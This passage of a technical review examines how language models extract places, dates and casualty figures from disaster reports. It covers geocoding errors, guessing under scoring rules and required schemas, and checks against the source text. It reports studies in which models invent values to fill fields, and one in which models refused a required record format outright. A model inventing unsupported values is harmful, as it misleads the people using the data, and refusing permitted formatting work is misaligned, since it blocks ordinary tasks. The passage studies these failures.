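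To keep the context available, Cafferata and colleagues used a language model agent for geocoding. It read the text around each place name, searched the GeoNames gazetteer as often as it needed, and selected an entry. They compared it with a rule-based geocoder from 2023 on 969 place names in 47 documents. The agent's selections were exactly right 88% of the time, compared with 69% for the older system, and it found 79% of the correct entries, compared with 59%.

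The older system placed "central Mediterranean" in Davao, in the Philippines, possibly because GeoNames lists "central" as an alternative name for Davao. It matched "Dar-fur" to Dar es Salaam in Tanzania, probably because the first three letters are the same. The agent located the Mediterranean correctly, and for "Dar-fur" it chose North Darfur, which is part of the right region.

When the agent chose the wrong place, its choice was often far from the correct one. Its precision was 91% both when any answer within 161 km (100 miles) counted as correct and when only the country had to be right. So about three-quarters of its wrong selections were more than 161 km away, and a similar number were in the wrong country.

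The improvement was very uneven across the world. The table gives the share of place names that each system failed to locate to within 161 km.

| Where the toponym is | Rule-based system | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 34% | 25% |
| Asia | 43% | 24% |
| Americas | 44% | 6% |
| Europe | 58% | 0% |
| Low-income countries | 30% | 25% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 44% | 21% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 42% | 23% |
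| High-income countries | 65% | 7% |

Error fell everywhere, and the gap between income groups narrowed from 35 to 18 percentage points, which Cafferata and colleagues present as a gain in fairness. But the gap between continents stayed at about 25 points. The old system did worst in Europe and in rich countries, while the agent does worst in Africa, Asia and the poorest countries, where most of the aid operations are. The zero for Europe is probably based on fewer than 20 names, so it's weak evidence, but the contrast between high-income and low-income countries does not depend on Europe alone.

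The disparity arises when the model chooses which place a name refers to, since GPT-5 missed only 1 or 2% of place names on every continent. Cafferata and colleagues point out that GeoNames also has geographic gaps, which the agent inherits. A model cannot select the right village if the gazetteer doesn't list it, and the closest match it does list may be in another country.

### Getting the extent right

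A system can identify the right place but get its extent wrong. For "eastern South Sudan", the agent chose Eastern Equatoria, a single state, while the annotators chose the whole country. The gazetteer has no entry for the eastern part of South Sudan, so every available answer is too large or too small.

Errors of extent turned out to be far more common than mistaken identity in the UNDRR records. The 3,572 records contained 5,463 mentions of places, and Nominatim returned an object for 4,435 of them. The researchers audited a random sample of 75 of these:

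- In 58 cases (77%), the object was the right place with the right extent.
- In 16 cases (21%), it was the right place with the wrong extent.
- In one case (1%), it was a different place.

In the audit, 74 of 75 places were correct, but this meant only that the object on the map was the place the text referred to and that its outline suited that place. The audit did not cover whether the disaster had affected the place. If the model lists the Motagua Fault as an affected place, the match is correct as long as the map shows that fault. Likewise, if a model had listed San José as flooded in the invented report, the match would have passed as long as the geocoder had found the correct San José.

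The sample also left out the 1,028 mentions, 19% of the total, for which the geocoder found nothing. With only 75 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of mistaken places runs from 0.2% to 7.2%.

Even so, the rate of mistaken identity is low compared with that of Cafferata and colleagues' agent. The wording of the location strings may explain part of the difference. For example, the UNDRR record for Hurricane Sandy gives "Port Reading, New Jersey" and "Linden, New Jersey", which a geocoder is unlikely to get wrong. Adding the state is an inference if the sentence doesn't mention it, but a safe one when the rest of the document makes the state clear.

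The harm from a wrong extent depends on how the data are used. Recording a province instead of a town doesn't affect a national count of floods, but it can ruin a study that compares each flood with rainfall in the recorded area, because most of the province may have stayed dry.

### Writing coordinates from memory

Some users skip the gazetteer and ask the model directly for latitude and longitude. The answers look precise because they have the right form and several decimal places.

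Truong and colleagues tested 14 models without tools or written-out reasoning. In one task, a model received a city's coordinates and had to name the place. Depending on the model, answers gave the right country 59 to 97% of the time, the right province or state 26 to 73%, and the right city 1 to 23%. The city scoring is somewhat harsh, because each city has a single reference point and a model that named the neighbouring town got no credit. City accuracy also varied by region, from an average of 14.7% in North America to 2.6% in South Asia.

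Another of their tests comes closer to extraction, which runs in the other direction, from names to coordinates. The model received a city's name and latitude and was asked for the longitude. On average, only 8.3% of answers fell within 0.1 degrees of the correct value, which is about 11 km at the equator. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 12.4%. Some questions were also difficult because they used a famous name for a less famous place. One asked about a San Diego at 10.3 degrees north, more than 2,000 km closer to the equator than the city in California. All 14 models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may well have memorized more coordinates.

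In *Coordinates from Context*, Masis and O'Connor (2025) found that three open models located places more accurately by reasoning from a description than by recalling their coordinates. They tested the models on 1,000 places whose Wikipedia articles describe them in relation to other places, as in "about midway between Winsford and Crewe". When the models received a place's name and country and had to recall its central point, their average errors ranged from 215 to 326 km. When they instead received the description, without the name, and the coordinates of the places it mentioned, their average errors ranged from 36 to 92 km.

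The same pattern appeared when the researchers built complete systems. Their best model was off by an average of 241 km when it used Google Maps coordinates for the neighbouring places, and 628 km when it used coordinates that another language model had recalled.

Averages like these can hide a few very large errors among many small ones. A common mistake was to drop or add a minus sign, such as writing a longitude of 95.163 instead of −95.163. Negative longitudes are west of Greenwich, so this would move a place near Houston to Tibet, about 13,000 km away. One such mistake in 1,000 answers adds 13 km to the average error. Masis and O'Connor suspect that models mix up two ways that texts mark the hemisphere, with a sign or with a letter, as in "45°N". Larger models flipped signs less often. Comparing the coordinates with a gazetteer would expose most of these errors.

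The models also made a less conspicuous error when asked for a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses a place. They often used the highest and lowest coordinates among the neighbouring places as its edges, so the box covered the space between the neighbours instead of the place itself.

Suppose a village of 2 km² lies midway between two towns that are 10 km apart north to south and 5 km apart east to west. A box with the towns at opposite corners covers 50 km². It contains the whole village, so its area recall (the share of the true area that it covers) is 100%, but its area precision (the share of the box that is correct) is only 4%. A reader could easily mistake the whole box for the village.

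For Llama 70B, supplying the neighbours' coordinates raised area recall from 17% to 43% but lowered precision from 20% to 17%. The best system in the study reached an area F1 of only 0.27. Coordinates can still help in other tasks. Truong and colleagues found that models wrongly put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States, but answered correctly when the question included both cities' coordinates. It seems better to have the model interpret the text and to take the coordinates from a database.

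### Taking the wrong date

A text often gives a date only in relation to another date. A model must find the time expression, connect it to the right event, and count from the right starting point, called the anchor. The invented flood record is wrong because it connects the date of the officials' meeting to the flood.

News systems normally work out relative dates from the article's publication date. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes Google's flood dataset Groundsource, for which Gemini converts expressions such as "last Tuesday" to calendar dates by counting from the day the article appeared.

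That is sensible, but it can fail without any sign of the error in the record. If the newspaper updates the flood report a week later and the web page then shows 21 May, "last weekend" becomes 16–17 May instead of 9–10 May. Quotations can cause a similar error. If an official said on Monday that a river had burst its banks "yesterday", and the article appeared on Thursday, a system that counts from Thursday will give Wednesday instead of Sunday. Some relative dates are also ambiguous in English. In a report from Thursday 14 May, "last Tuesday" could mean 12 May or 5 May.

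Dates are harder to extract from institutional reports than from news, because the reports often describe disasters from years or decades earlier. In one UNDRR document, GPT-5 dated six of seven events "past two years before 2010-10". It dated the seventh "most recently before 2010-10-28", although the evidence it recorded contained only "in the past two years". The model had combined a vague phrase with what appears to be part of the document's own date. A person can see what happened, but software that takes the first date-like string will file these events under October 2010.

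A publication date can also replace the event date. Andreozzi and colleagues looked for records whose only date was a year that matched the year of publication. One such record gave 2018 for the Cape Town drought. That year is defensible because the drought lasted from 2015 to 2018, but the record doesn't show whether the model took it from the text or from the document's details. Many reports describe events from the year they were published, so a match is a reason to check the record but doesn't prove an error.

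A field's format influences which mistakes appear. The UNDRR schema allowed free phrases, and the first dates in the records included 428 different phrases, such as "summer 2007" and "2017 Atlantic hurricane season", which someone has to convert before the records can go on a timeline. A schema that requires a full calendar date would avoid that work, but it would force the model to invent a day for "summer 2007", and nobody could later tell that the day was invented.

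### How accurate are the UNDRR records?

To measure accuracy, Andreozzi and colleagues annotated 217 document windows by hand without seeing any model's output. In 171 they found at least one event. They then ran ten models on the same windows. GPT-5 scored as follows on the 171:

| Field | Values returned | Matched the reference | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 277 | 249 | 14 | 92.2 |
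| Year | 459 | 413 | 32 | 91.4 |
| Location (fuzzy match) | 742 | 582 | 126 | 80.3 |

Locations account for 160 of the 234 wrong values. Under exact string matching, the F1 for locations falls to 66.3. All ten models did worse on locations than on hazards or years, including the newer GPT-5.4, which reached 82.9 under fuzzy matching.

Both location scores have flaws. Exact matching penalises answers that differ only in wording, and GPT-5 mini scored only 30.0 under it, compared with 69.8 under fuzzy matching. Fuzzy matching compares the sets of words in two strings and gives full marks if all the words of one appear in the other, so "Texas" matches "Paris, Texas" even though it leaves out the town.

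The date score is lenient too, because only the year has to match. The flood record's wrong date of 12 May 2026 would have counted as correct. The researchers also pooled all the values in a document before comparing them. If a report describes a flood in 2010 and an earthquake in 2015, and the model swaps the two years, its score doesn't change. The study therefore doesn't measure how often the model attaches a value to the wrong event, which is a serious gap for documents that describe several disasters.

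Even under these lenient rules, all three fields were right in only 44.4% of documents. About 78% of GPT-5's location strings matched the reference, and the audit found that the geocoder returned the right place and extent for 77% of the strings it resolved. If the two kinds of error are independent, roughly 60% of the mapped locations have both the right string and the right place and extent.

GPT-5 also reported events in 11 (24%) of the 46 windows that the researchers treated as having none, four of which the annotators had labelled unclear. These invented or doubtful events don't lower the scores in the table, which cover only the 171 windows with events.

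The 24% figure is probably too high for ordinary documents because of how the researchers drew the sample. They took 167 of the 217 windows from documents in which the earlier production run, also with GPT-5, had reported an event. The annotators found no clear event in ten of those windows, which were in the sample only because GPT-5 had reported something. The other 36 windows without events came from a random draw, and the production run had reported nothing in any of them. A more useful figure is 6%, the share of the 167 documents with reported events in which the annotators could not confirm any event.

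The choice of prompt may have affected this. The researchers tried five prompts on 400 documents and chose the one that produced the most high-confidence documents and the most places on the map (153, compared with at most 70 for the others). They did not compare how many of each prompt's places were correct.

### How accurate is Groundsource?

Groundsource works on a much larger scale. Its first dataset contains 2.6 million records of floods since 2000, extracted from news articles in 80 languages that Google translated into English. Gemini separates reports of actual floods from warnings and policy discussions, then extracts the dates and places. Google Maps then turns each place into an area on the map.

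When reviewers at Google checked records by hand, 60% were accurate in both location and timing. Another 22% were close enough to be useful, for a total of 82%. Zlydenko and colleagues give two examples of what counts as close enough: the right administrative district, or a date within one day of the flood's reported peak.

According to *google groundsource explorer*, an independent guide to the dataset, the reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen records. Given that sample size, the share of unusable records, estimated at 18%, could be between about 14% and 22%, or roughly 370,000 to 570,000 records in the full dataset. Several of these records may describe the same flood, since one large flood can produce an entry for each neighbourhood or town.

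In *Groundsource*, a conference abstract from the same group, Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) report about 800,000 events with "an estimated 75% precision". The abstract doesn't define precision or describe how the researchers estimated it. Its data cover more than 100 countries, while the published dataset covers more than 150, so it most likely describes an earlier or smaller version. The 75% could be the share of usable records in that version, or the share that met a standard stricter than "usable" but looser than "accurate". Only the 60% and 82% figures should be applied to the 2.6 million records.

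Whether 82% is good enough depends on the purpose. Google uses the records to train and test flash flood forecasts, and a model that learns from millions of examples can tolerate some that are a day late, but someone who looks up a single flood for an insurance claim needs the right date. The dataset also includes 85 to 100% of the severe floods that an international alert system recorded between 2020 and 2026, so it misses few major disasters, but this doesn't show that a given record is correct.

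The newsletter alphasignalai, in *Google turns news reports into data with Gemini to predict flash floods*, describes some of the unusable records, in which the system had mapped a city to the wrong country or produced a wrong date from vague reporting. The newsletter gives no count of either error.

Google's filters can't remove most errors of this kind. They discard any event that covers more than 5,000 km², stretches over more than 500 km or lasts longer than a week. They catch the error when the system marks a whole country but the article named a town. But if the system picks a town of the same name in another country, the mapped area is about as small as the correct one, and the record passes.

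## Why do models fill a field with a guess?

When a text doesn't give a value, a model can usually return null, but it often returns a plausible value instead. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one can affect the same field. In the invented flood report, for example, the model put Santa Rosa in California. Its training data may have mentioned the Californian city more often, or its training may have rewarded answers over blanks. The schema may not have allowed a blank, or the instructions may not have said whether to infer a region. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, and only the effect of the schema has been tested much on extraction itself.

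### Knowledge from training competes with the text

A model's token probabilities depend on its training data as well as the prompt. If that data mentions Santa Rosa in California far more often than any other Santa Rosa, "California" starts with a high probability, and a weak cue in the text for a different place may not lower it enough to change the answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training alone makes California 20 times as likely as Costa Rica, and that the accent in "San José" shifts the odds toward Costa Rica by a factor of four. The odds are then 20 to 4, so California still has a probability of 83% if these are the only two candidates. If the report had mentioned the Costa Rican Red Cross, which might shift the odds by a factor of 1,000, Costa Rica would have been far more likely. A model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the arithmetic shows how a common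 association can outweigh a cue that a careful reader would notice.

Written text favours famous places. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, point out that Sydney appears more often with distant Melbourne than with Canada Bay, one of its own suburbs. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), which tested models on questions about time and place, found them more accurate on locations that probably occur often in training data, but found no clear bias towards Western countries as such.

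A model can also choose a wrong answer because it is more famous than the correct one. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions and measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici.

Researchers test the influence of memory directly by giving a model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, a situation called context-memory conflict. As *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) recounts, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages in 2021 and found that models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that contradicted the models' memory, and the models followed the passages 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes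 the difference to the quality of the evidence, though the 2024 study also used newer models.

The type of task matters too, and the most useful experiment for extraction tests its effect. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified questions that a model answered the same way however they worded the prompt. They then gave it passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model might attribute the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact. In the plausible contradiction, the cause was Mars's gravity, and in the absurd one it was a dance party.

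All six models did worse on passages that contradicted their beliefs when they had to interpret the passage, despite instructions to ignore those beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, about 31 percentage points between passages that matched its beliefs and absurd ones. Repeating the passage in the prompt helped. Contradiction made little difference when the task was to copy the sentence that answered the question.

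By analogy, a model should easily copy "Santa Rosa" into the place field, because the words are in the text. It is more likely to get the region field wrong, because it has to infer the region. Ordinary news reports would probably cause a smaller gap than the 31 points found here, however, because few are as absurd as the dance party.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least likely to override a model's memory on facts that change over time or that people dispute. These two properties predicted resistance to the passage more consistently than a fact's popularity did. In extraction, the name of a minister or of a recently redrawn district may therefore be at more risk of being replaced from memory than the name of a well-known city.

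In all of these conflict experiments, the text contradicts the model's memory, whereas the flood report doesn't mention a region. Because the report gives no alternative to California, models probably fill such gaps from memory more readily than these experiments suggest.

### Scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, a student who doesn't know the answer should always guess. The paper argues that models learn to guess because developers train and select them to do well on tests scored this way.

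The rule is easy to derive. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a null 0 points and a wrong answer −k points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score of a guess is

p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k.

This is greater than zero, the score for null, when

p > k/(1 + k).

Suppose the model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right:

| Penalty k | A guess pays if p exceeds | Expected score at p = 60% | Better choice |
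|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Null |

Kalai and colleagues instead propose that each test state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which gives the same rule. (For t = 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", though perhaps less than for a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

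Extraction needs a slightly different rule because null can be the correct answer as well as a way to decline. Suppose the scorer gives 1 point for a correct null and 0 for a null where the text did give a value, and let q be the chance that the reference record has null. A guess has a higher expected score than null only if p > (k + q)/(1 + k). For the region of Santa Rosa, a model might estimate a 40% chance that null is correct and a 50% chance that California is. With no penalty, the threshold is 40% and the model should write California. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 70%, so it should write null. Extraction tests that give points for correct nulls therefore discourage some guessing even without a penalty. But a general-purpose model has also been trained and tested extensively on other tasks.

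Training experiments support the idea that rewards affect guessing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a model on problems with numerical answers, using the same scheme of 1 for a right answer, 0 for no answer and a penalty for a wrong one. The model began with 70% accuracy on the problems it answered, so under the rule it should stop answering when the penalty is above about 2.3. Below that penalty it kept answering, and at a penalty about four times as high it stopped within 80 training steps. At a penalty of about 2.9 it still answered 94% of the time, but this fits the rule because its accuracy had risen during training, past the 75% above which answering scores better on average than not answering.

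*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applies the same argument to reasoning models. Much of their training rewards a correct final answer but gives no reward for declining to answer. The paper cites AbstentionBench, a test built from 20 datasets, on which training for reasoning reduced appropriate refusals by 24% on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models.

### Objections to the scoring account

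*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the explanation altogether. It argues that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has to produce a next token and has no internal representation of what it does and doesn't know. According to the paper, rewards can change only how often a model guesses, and the only fix is an outside program that checks each claim against a database and blocks those that fail.

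The first part of this argument is weak, because a model can produce null as a token too. The claim about missing internal representations conflicts with *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which reports that models' internal states carry information about their errors and that, in an experiment on one model, confidence had a causal effect on whether it abstained. The success of an outside checker also doesn't show that training can't reduce guessing. Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that better rewards can't supply a missing fact, but Kalai and colleagues don't claim they can. They argue that a model makes some errors before any exam-style training. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

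*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) largely accepts Kalai and colleagues' argument but raises a more serious objection, that they don't measure how much guessing comes from incentives and how much from missing knowledge. A model that confuses two towns may return the wrong one with high confidence, and a penalty for wrong answers would not stop it.

The rule also works only if p is roughly right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule creates an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can estimate its own chance of success. If the model gives California a 95% chance of being correct when the real chance is 50%, it will answer even at a penalty of 3.

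Models are poor at following a penalty stated in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although the instructions told it to answer whenever it was at least 10% confident. Declining that many would be correct only if its chance of being right was below 10% on nearly half of the questions. In other work the paper reviews, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. A sentence such as "return null if the report does not give the region" may therefore have more effect than a list of points and deductions.

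### How readily do current models guess?

Current models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate leaves out correct answers, so it shows what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. The autumn 2026 results include:

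| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |

The GPT-6.2 figures come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Each rate is a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it gives a wrong answer to about 24% of all questions (0.59 × 40%).

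A model can evidently have a strong memory and still guess often. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy after Claude Fable 5.2, yet when it doesn't get a question right, it usually gives a wrong answer rather than declining. A model can also guess rarely without declining nearly everything. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Carbon gets about 59% of questions right and only about 5% wrong. These differences between leading models suggest that developers have a good deal of control over guessing.

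AA-Omniscience, however, tests recall from memory, not extraction from a supplied text. A model that guesses at an obscure legal fact may still leave the region field empty when a report doesn't mention a region. The test results are a reason to check how a model handles missing values before using it, but they don't predict what share of the values in a table will be wrong.

### Required fields and closed lists

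A model has to guess when the text gives no value for a required field that can't be null. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested this by keeping the text and question the same and changing only the answer format.

In one set of tests, a model had to describe how people had reacted to a social media post. It received the post with its counts of 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies. It answered in prose, in a schema that allowed null or "insufficient evidence", or in a schema with required fields and neither option. The table gives the share of outputs that contained an invented reaction.

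| Model | Prose | Blank allowed | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The effect of the schema is clearest in GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, in none of the records that allowed a blank, and in all 40 records that didn't allow one. Haiku's rate was 0% because it refused the format every time and wrote an explanation in prose instead of a record. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Such a refusal avoids a false value but can stop software that expects a record.

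The schema explains much less of the other models' behavior. Sonnet and most of the open models invented reactions in over 80% of their prose answers, where no schema was involved, and allowing a blank barely helped. The experiment therefore suggests that a required field can make a model invent values even if it rarely does so in prose, but that making the field nullable doesn't fix a model that often invents them anyway.

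Allowing a blank doesn't always stop a model from guessing when software enforces the schema. Usman ran five small open models with a decoder that permitted "insufficient evidence" or null. In 40 trials each, none used either option for the sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction. Two did sometimes choose "insufficient evidence" for the level of controversy, so the option was available.

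The type of field also matters. In a second set of tests, a support ticket recorded a phone call but contained no transcript. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's sentiment from a closed list, and it guessed in all 20 trials, for example choosing "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three previous contacts. In the quotation field, which accepted any text, it wrote that no quote was available. When the ticket included the transcript, all four commercial models filled every field correctly.

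Both sets of tests use artificial texts with nothing to extract, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary records contain invented values. The results do help explain why enforcing a schema had only a small effect on value accuracy in the benchmarks described earlier. As Usman points out, such benchmarks score fields for which the text has an answer.

### Lists with a minimum length

In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) found similar pressure with real documents. They gave eight open models 558 texts, including emails, receipts and job advertisements, and asked them to list items such as requests or skills. Some schemas required a minimum number of entries. One email contained a single request, but the schema required three, so Qwen3.5-9B added a sentence of explanation and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

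For 105 of the documents, the correct list was empty. The table shows how often the models listed something anyway.

| Condition | Outputs with at least one entry |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.9% |
| Minimum of one, stated in the prompt | 42.3% |
| Minimum of one, enforced | 82.4% |
| Minimum of one, enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 30.0% |

A third of the outputs were wrong even without a minimum number of entries, so the schema isn't the only cause. (GPT-NER, an older system for labelling names, had the same trouble with sentences that contained no names.) But requiring at least one entry more than doubled the error, and allowing "N/A" removed the increase. With larger minimums, "N/A" helped less, reducing the share of lists with too many entries from 90% to 51%.

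Barali and Paudel also added a line telling the model to list whatever was available if there were fewer items than the minimum. On average, this removed the padding caused by the minimum, but the share of real items the models missed rose from 17% to 24%.

The models were arguably only following instructions. The prompt called for all the requests, the schema required three, and no truthful list could satisfy both. Barali and Paudel counter that the instruction about the document should take priority because the schema's author wrote the schema before seeing the document. That is reasonable, but the schema's designer is at least as much to blame as the model. Such schemas are not rare. In a collection of 9,542 real schemas, 7.7% required at least one entry in some list of strings or objects.

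When Qwen3.5-9B wrote out its reasoning first, the share of lists padded with extra entries rose from about 45% to over 80%. In nearly nine out of ten padded outputs, the reasoning mentioned that there were too few items. At least in this case, a failure to notice the shortage can't be the main explanation.

Some programs reject a list that is too short and send the error message back to the model, which can make guessing more common. When Barali and Paudel did this once for each short list from Qwen3.5-9B, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 10% to 69%.

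### Missing numbers in radiology reports

Hospital data are more reassuring about prompts that allow a missing value. In *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026) had four models extract three measurements, using 300 reports for each. The prompts told the models to answer "not reported" or a similar phrase if the measurement was missing.

| Measurement | Reports without it | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy | GPT-5-mini accuracy |
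|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bone density score | 5 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Width of the common bile duct | 41 | 86.0% | 99.7% |
| Largest lung nodule | 4 | 95.3% | 99.7% |

Only the bile duct task has enough missing values to be informative. The published percentages imply that Llama, a small and now old model, was correct on 39 of the 41 reports that didn't give a width, and GPT-5-mini was correct on 40. Most of Llama's errors on this task were in reports that did give the width.

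The researchers then asked for only a single number or the phrase "not reported". On the same 41 reports, Llama's correct answers fell from 39 to 15, while GPT-5-mini still had 39. The scoring also became stricter and counted any extra wording as an error, so some of Llama's 26 errors may have been extra wording rather than invented widths.

Llama did much worse when a question depended on a measurement that the report might not include. One task asked whether a PET scan had found any area with an SUVmax above 5, outside two regions of the head. SUVmax measures how strongly tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. The prompt didn't explain what to do if a report gave no SUVmax. In 75 cases, Llama assumed values that didn't exist, which was the most common error by any model on any task in the study. GPT-5-mini got 99.7% of the reports right on this task.

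A field name can contain the same kind of assumption. "Number of deaths" suggests that somebody died, and a model might fill it with the 2 from the flood report's "Two people are missing." A designer could add a field that asks whether the report mentions any deaths, and have the model fill in the number only if it does. The designer could also add a separate field for people missing, where 2 would be the correct value.

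### Does the instruction allow inference?

A model may also fill in California because the instruction doesn't rule out inferring the region. "Extract the region" could mean the region that the report names or the region where the place most likely is, and California is a sensible answer under the second reading.

Datasets for training and testing extraction systems often require such inferences. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) examined datasets of facts about people, including some hand-labelled ones. To interpret "Idaho businesswoman", a system has to know that Idaho is a place. If a text says someone was born in New York, the label may depend on whether the annotator took it to mean the city or the state. A general instruction to extract information therefore doesn't specify what a model should do with Santa Rosa.

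A clear instruction can reduce guessing, but it may not work when the schema requires a value. When Usman told models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data, the share of prose answers with an invented reaction fell from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction had no effect on four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, which still invented a reaction every time. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by filling the record with nulls. These tests used only ten trials per model, but they suggest changing the schema and the instruction together.

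A blanket ban on inference would also rule out converting "last weekend" to a date, so the rule has to differ by field. The instructions could require the model to work out relative event dates from the date of the report, and to return null for the region unless the report names it or leaves only one possibility.

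## What do checks against the source text and reference databases catch?

Clear instructions and a schema that allows nulls reduce guessing, but some guesses still reach the record. A program can look for them without relying on a model's judgement by testing whether a value has the right type, occurs in the text, agrees with the other fields and appears in a gazetteer. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they miss many wrong values, because a wrong value often has the right type, occurs in the text and names a real place.

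### Four checks on the flood record

The weakest check compares each value with the schema. It would reject a death toll of −2 or a date of 31 February, but every value in the invented flood record passes.

A stronger check searches the source text for the value:

1. Convert the text and the value to the same form, with lower-case letters, single spaces, one style of quotation mark, and digits for number words ("two" becomes "2").
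2. Search for the value as a whole word or phrase. (A search for any matching characters would find "2" inside "2026".)
3. If there is no exact match, compare the value with each passage of similar length and calculate how similar they are.
4. Accept the value if the best score reaches a set threshold, and otherwise flag it.

Step 3 is called fuzzy matching. One common score is

similarity = 100 × (1 − d/(m + n)),

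where m and n are the lengths of the two strings and d is the number of single-character deletions and insertions that turn one into the other. "Santa Rossa" scores 95 against "Santa Rosa", so a threshold of 85 forgives the typing error. "Santa Rita" scores 80 and fails. The same threshold is dangerous for numbers, because "Ten people are missing" scores 91 against "Two people are missing". A program should therefore require numbers to match exactly.

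Searching the source text for an extracted date fails if the text says only "last weekend". Many systems therefore ask the model to quote a supporting passage for each value, then search for the quotation instead.

The other two checks use outside data. One tests whether the fields agree, for example whether the stated region contains the stated town. The other looks up the place itself. Ronco, Delforge and colleagues (2025), in *Subnational Geocoding of Global Disasters Using Large Language Models*, describe a lookup that does both:

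1. Convert names to lower case and remove accents, text in brackets, and general words such as "district".
2. Match the region to an entry in the database.
3. Search for the place only among the units inside that region.
4. Keep the best match if its similarity score, which combines several comparisons, is above 85 out of 100.

The table shows how the flood record fares. For the quotation check, it assumes that the model quotes the words in brackets.

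| Value | Type rule | Value in text | Quotation in text | Field agreement and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Rosa (correct) | pass | pass | pass ("Santa Rosa") | pass |
| California | pass | flag | pass ("Santa Rosa") | pass |
| United States | pass | flag | pass ("Santa Rosa") | pass |
| 12 May 2026 | pass | flag | pass ("Tuesday") | does not apply |
| 2 deaths | pass | pass | pass ("Two people") | does not apply |

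Searching the report for each value works best here. It flags three of the four wrong values and doesn't flag the correct place. But it would also have flagged the correct date, 9–10 May 2026, because the report doesn't contain those words either. A program can avoid this false alarm by calculating the date from the quoted expression and the date of the report.

Field agreement and the lookup don't flag California as an error because California has a Santa Rosa. They would flag a record that listed California as a region of Costa Rica. The lookup would be more useful if it returned every match instead of the best one, since a second Santa Rosa in Costa Rica would show that the name alone doesn't identify the region. The lookup also begins by removing accents, including the one in "San José", which is the report's best hint of a Spanish-speaking country.

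### Removing what the text does not contain

Type rules catch little when the model already has the schema's permitted values. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) used a model to extract traits such as toxicity and preferred temperature for about 410,000 species from short Chinese descriptions. Of 10.8 million possible values, the rules on types, ranges and permitted terms rejected only 0.09%, while a search for the exact quotation rejected 9.46%. The model gave no value for another 37%. Andreozzi and colleagues checked 3,760 hazard labels in their UN disaster records and found none outside the permitted list.

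Rejection counts don't show how many of the rejected values were wrong. To measure a check's benefit, researchers need to score the output against a reference record both with and without the check.

Perot, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed *LMDX*, an influential early system that made exact matching part of the extraction, for forms and receipts, where the same number can appear in several places. The software first reads the page and adds two numbers to each line of text to mark its position. The model must return each value with the position of the line it came from. A program then discards the value unless that line contains exactly the same text.

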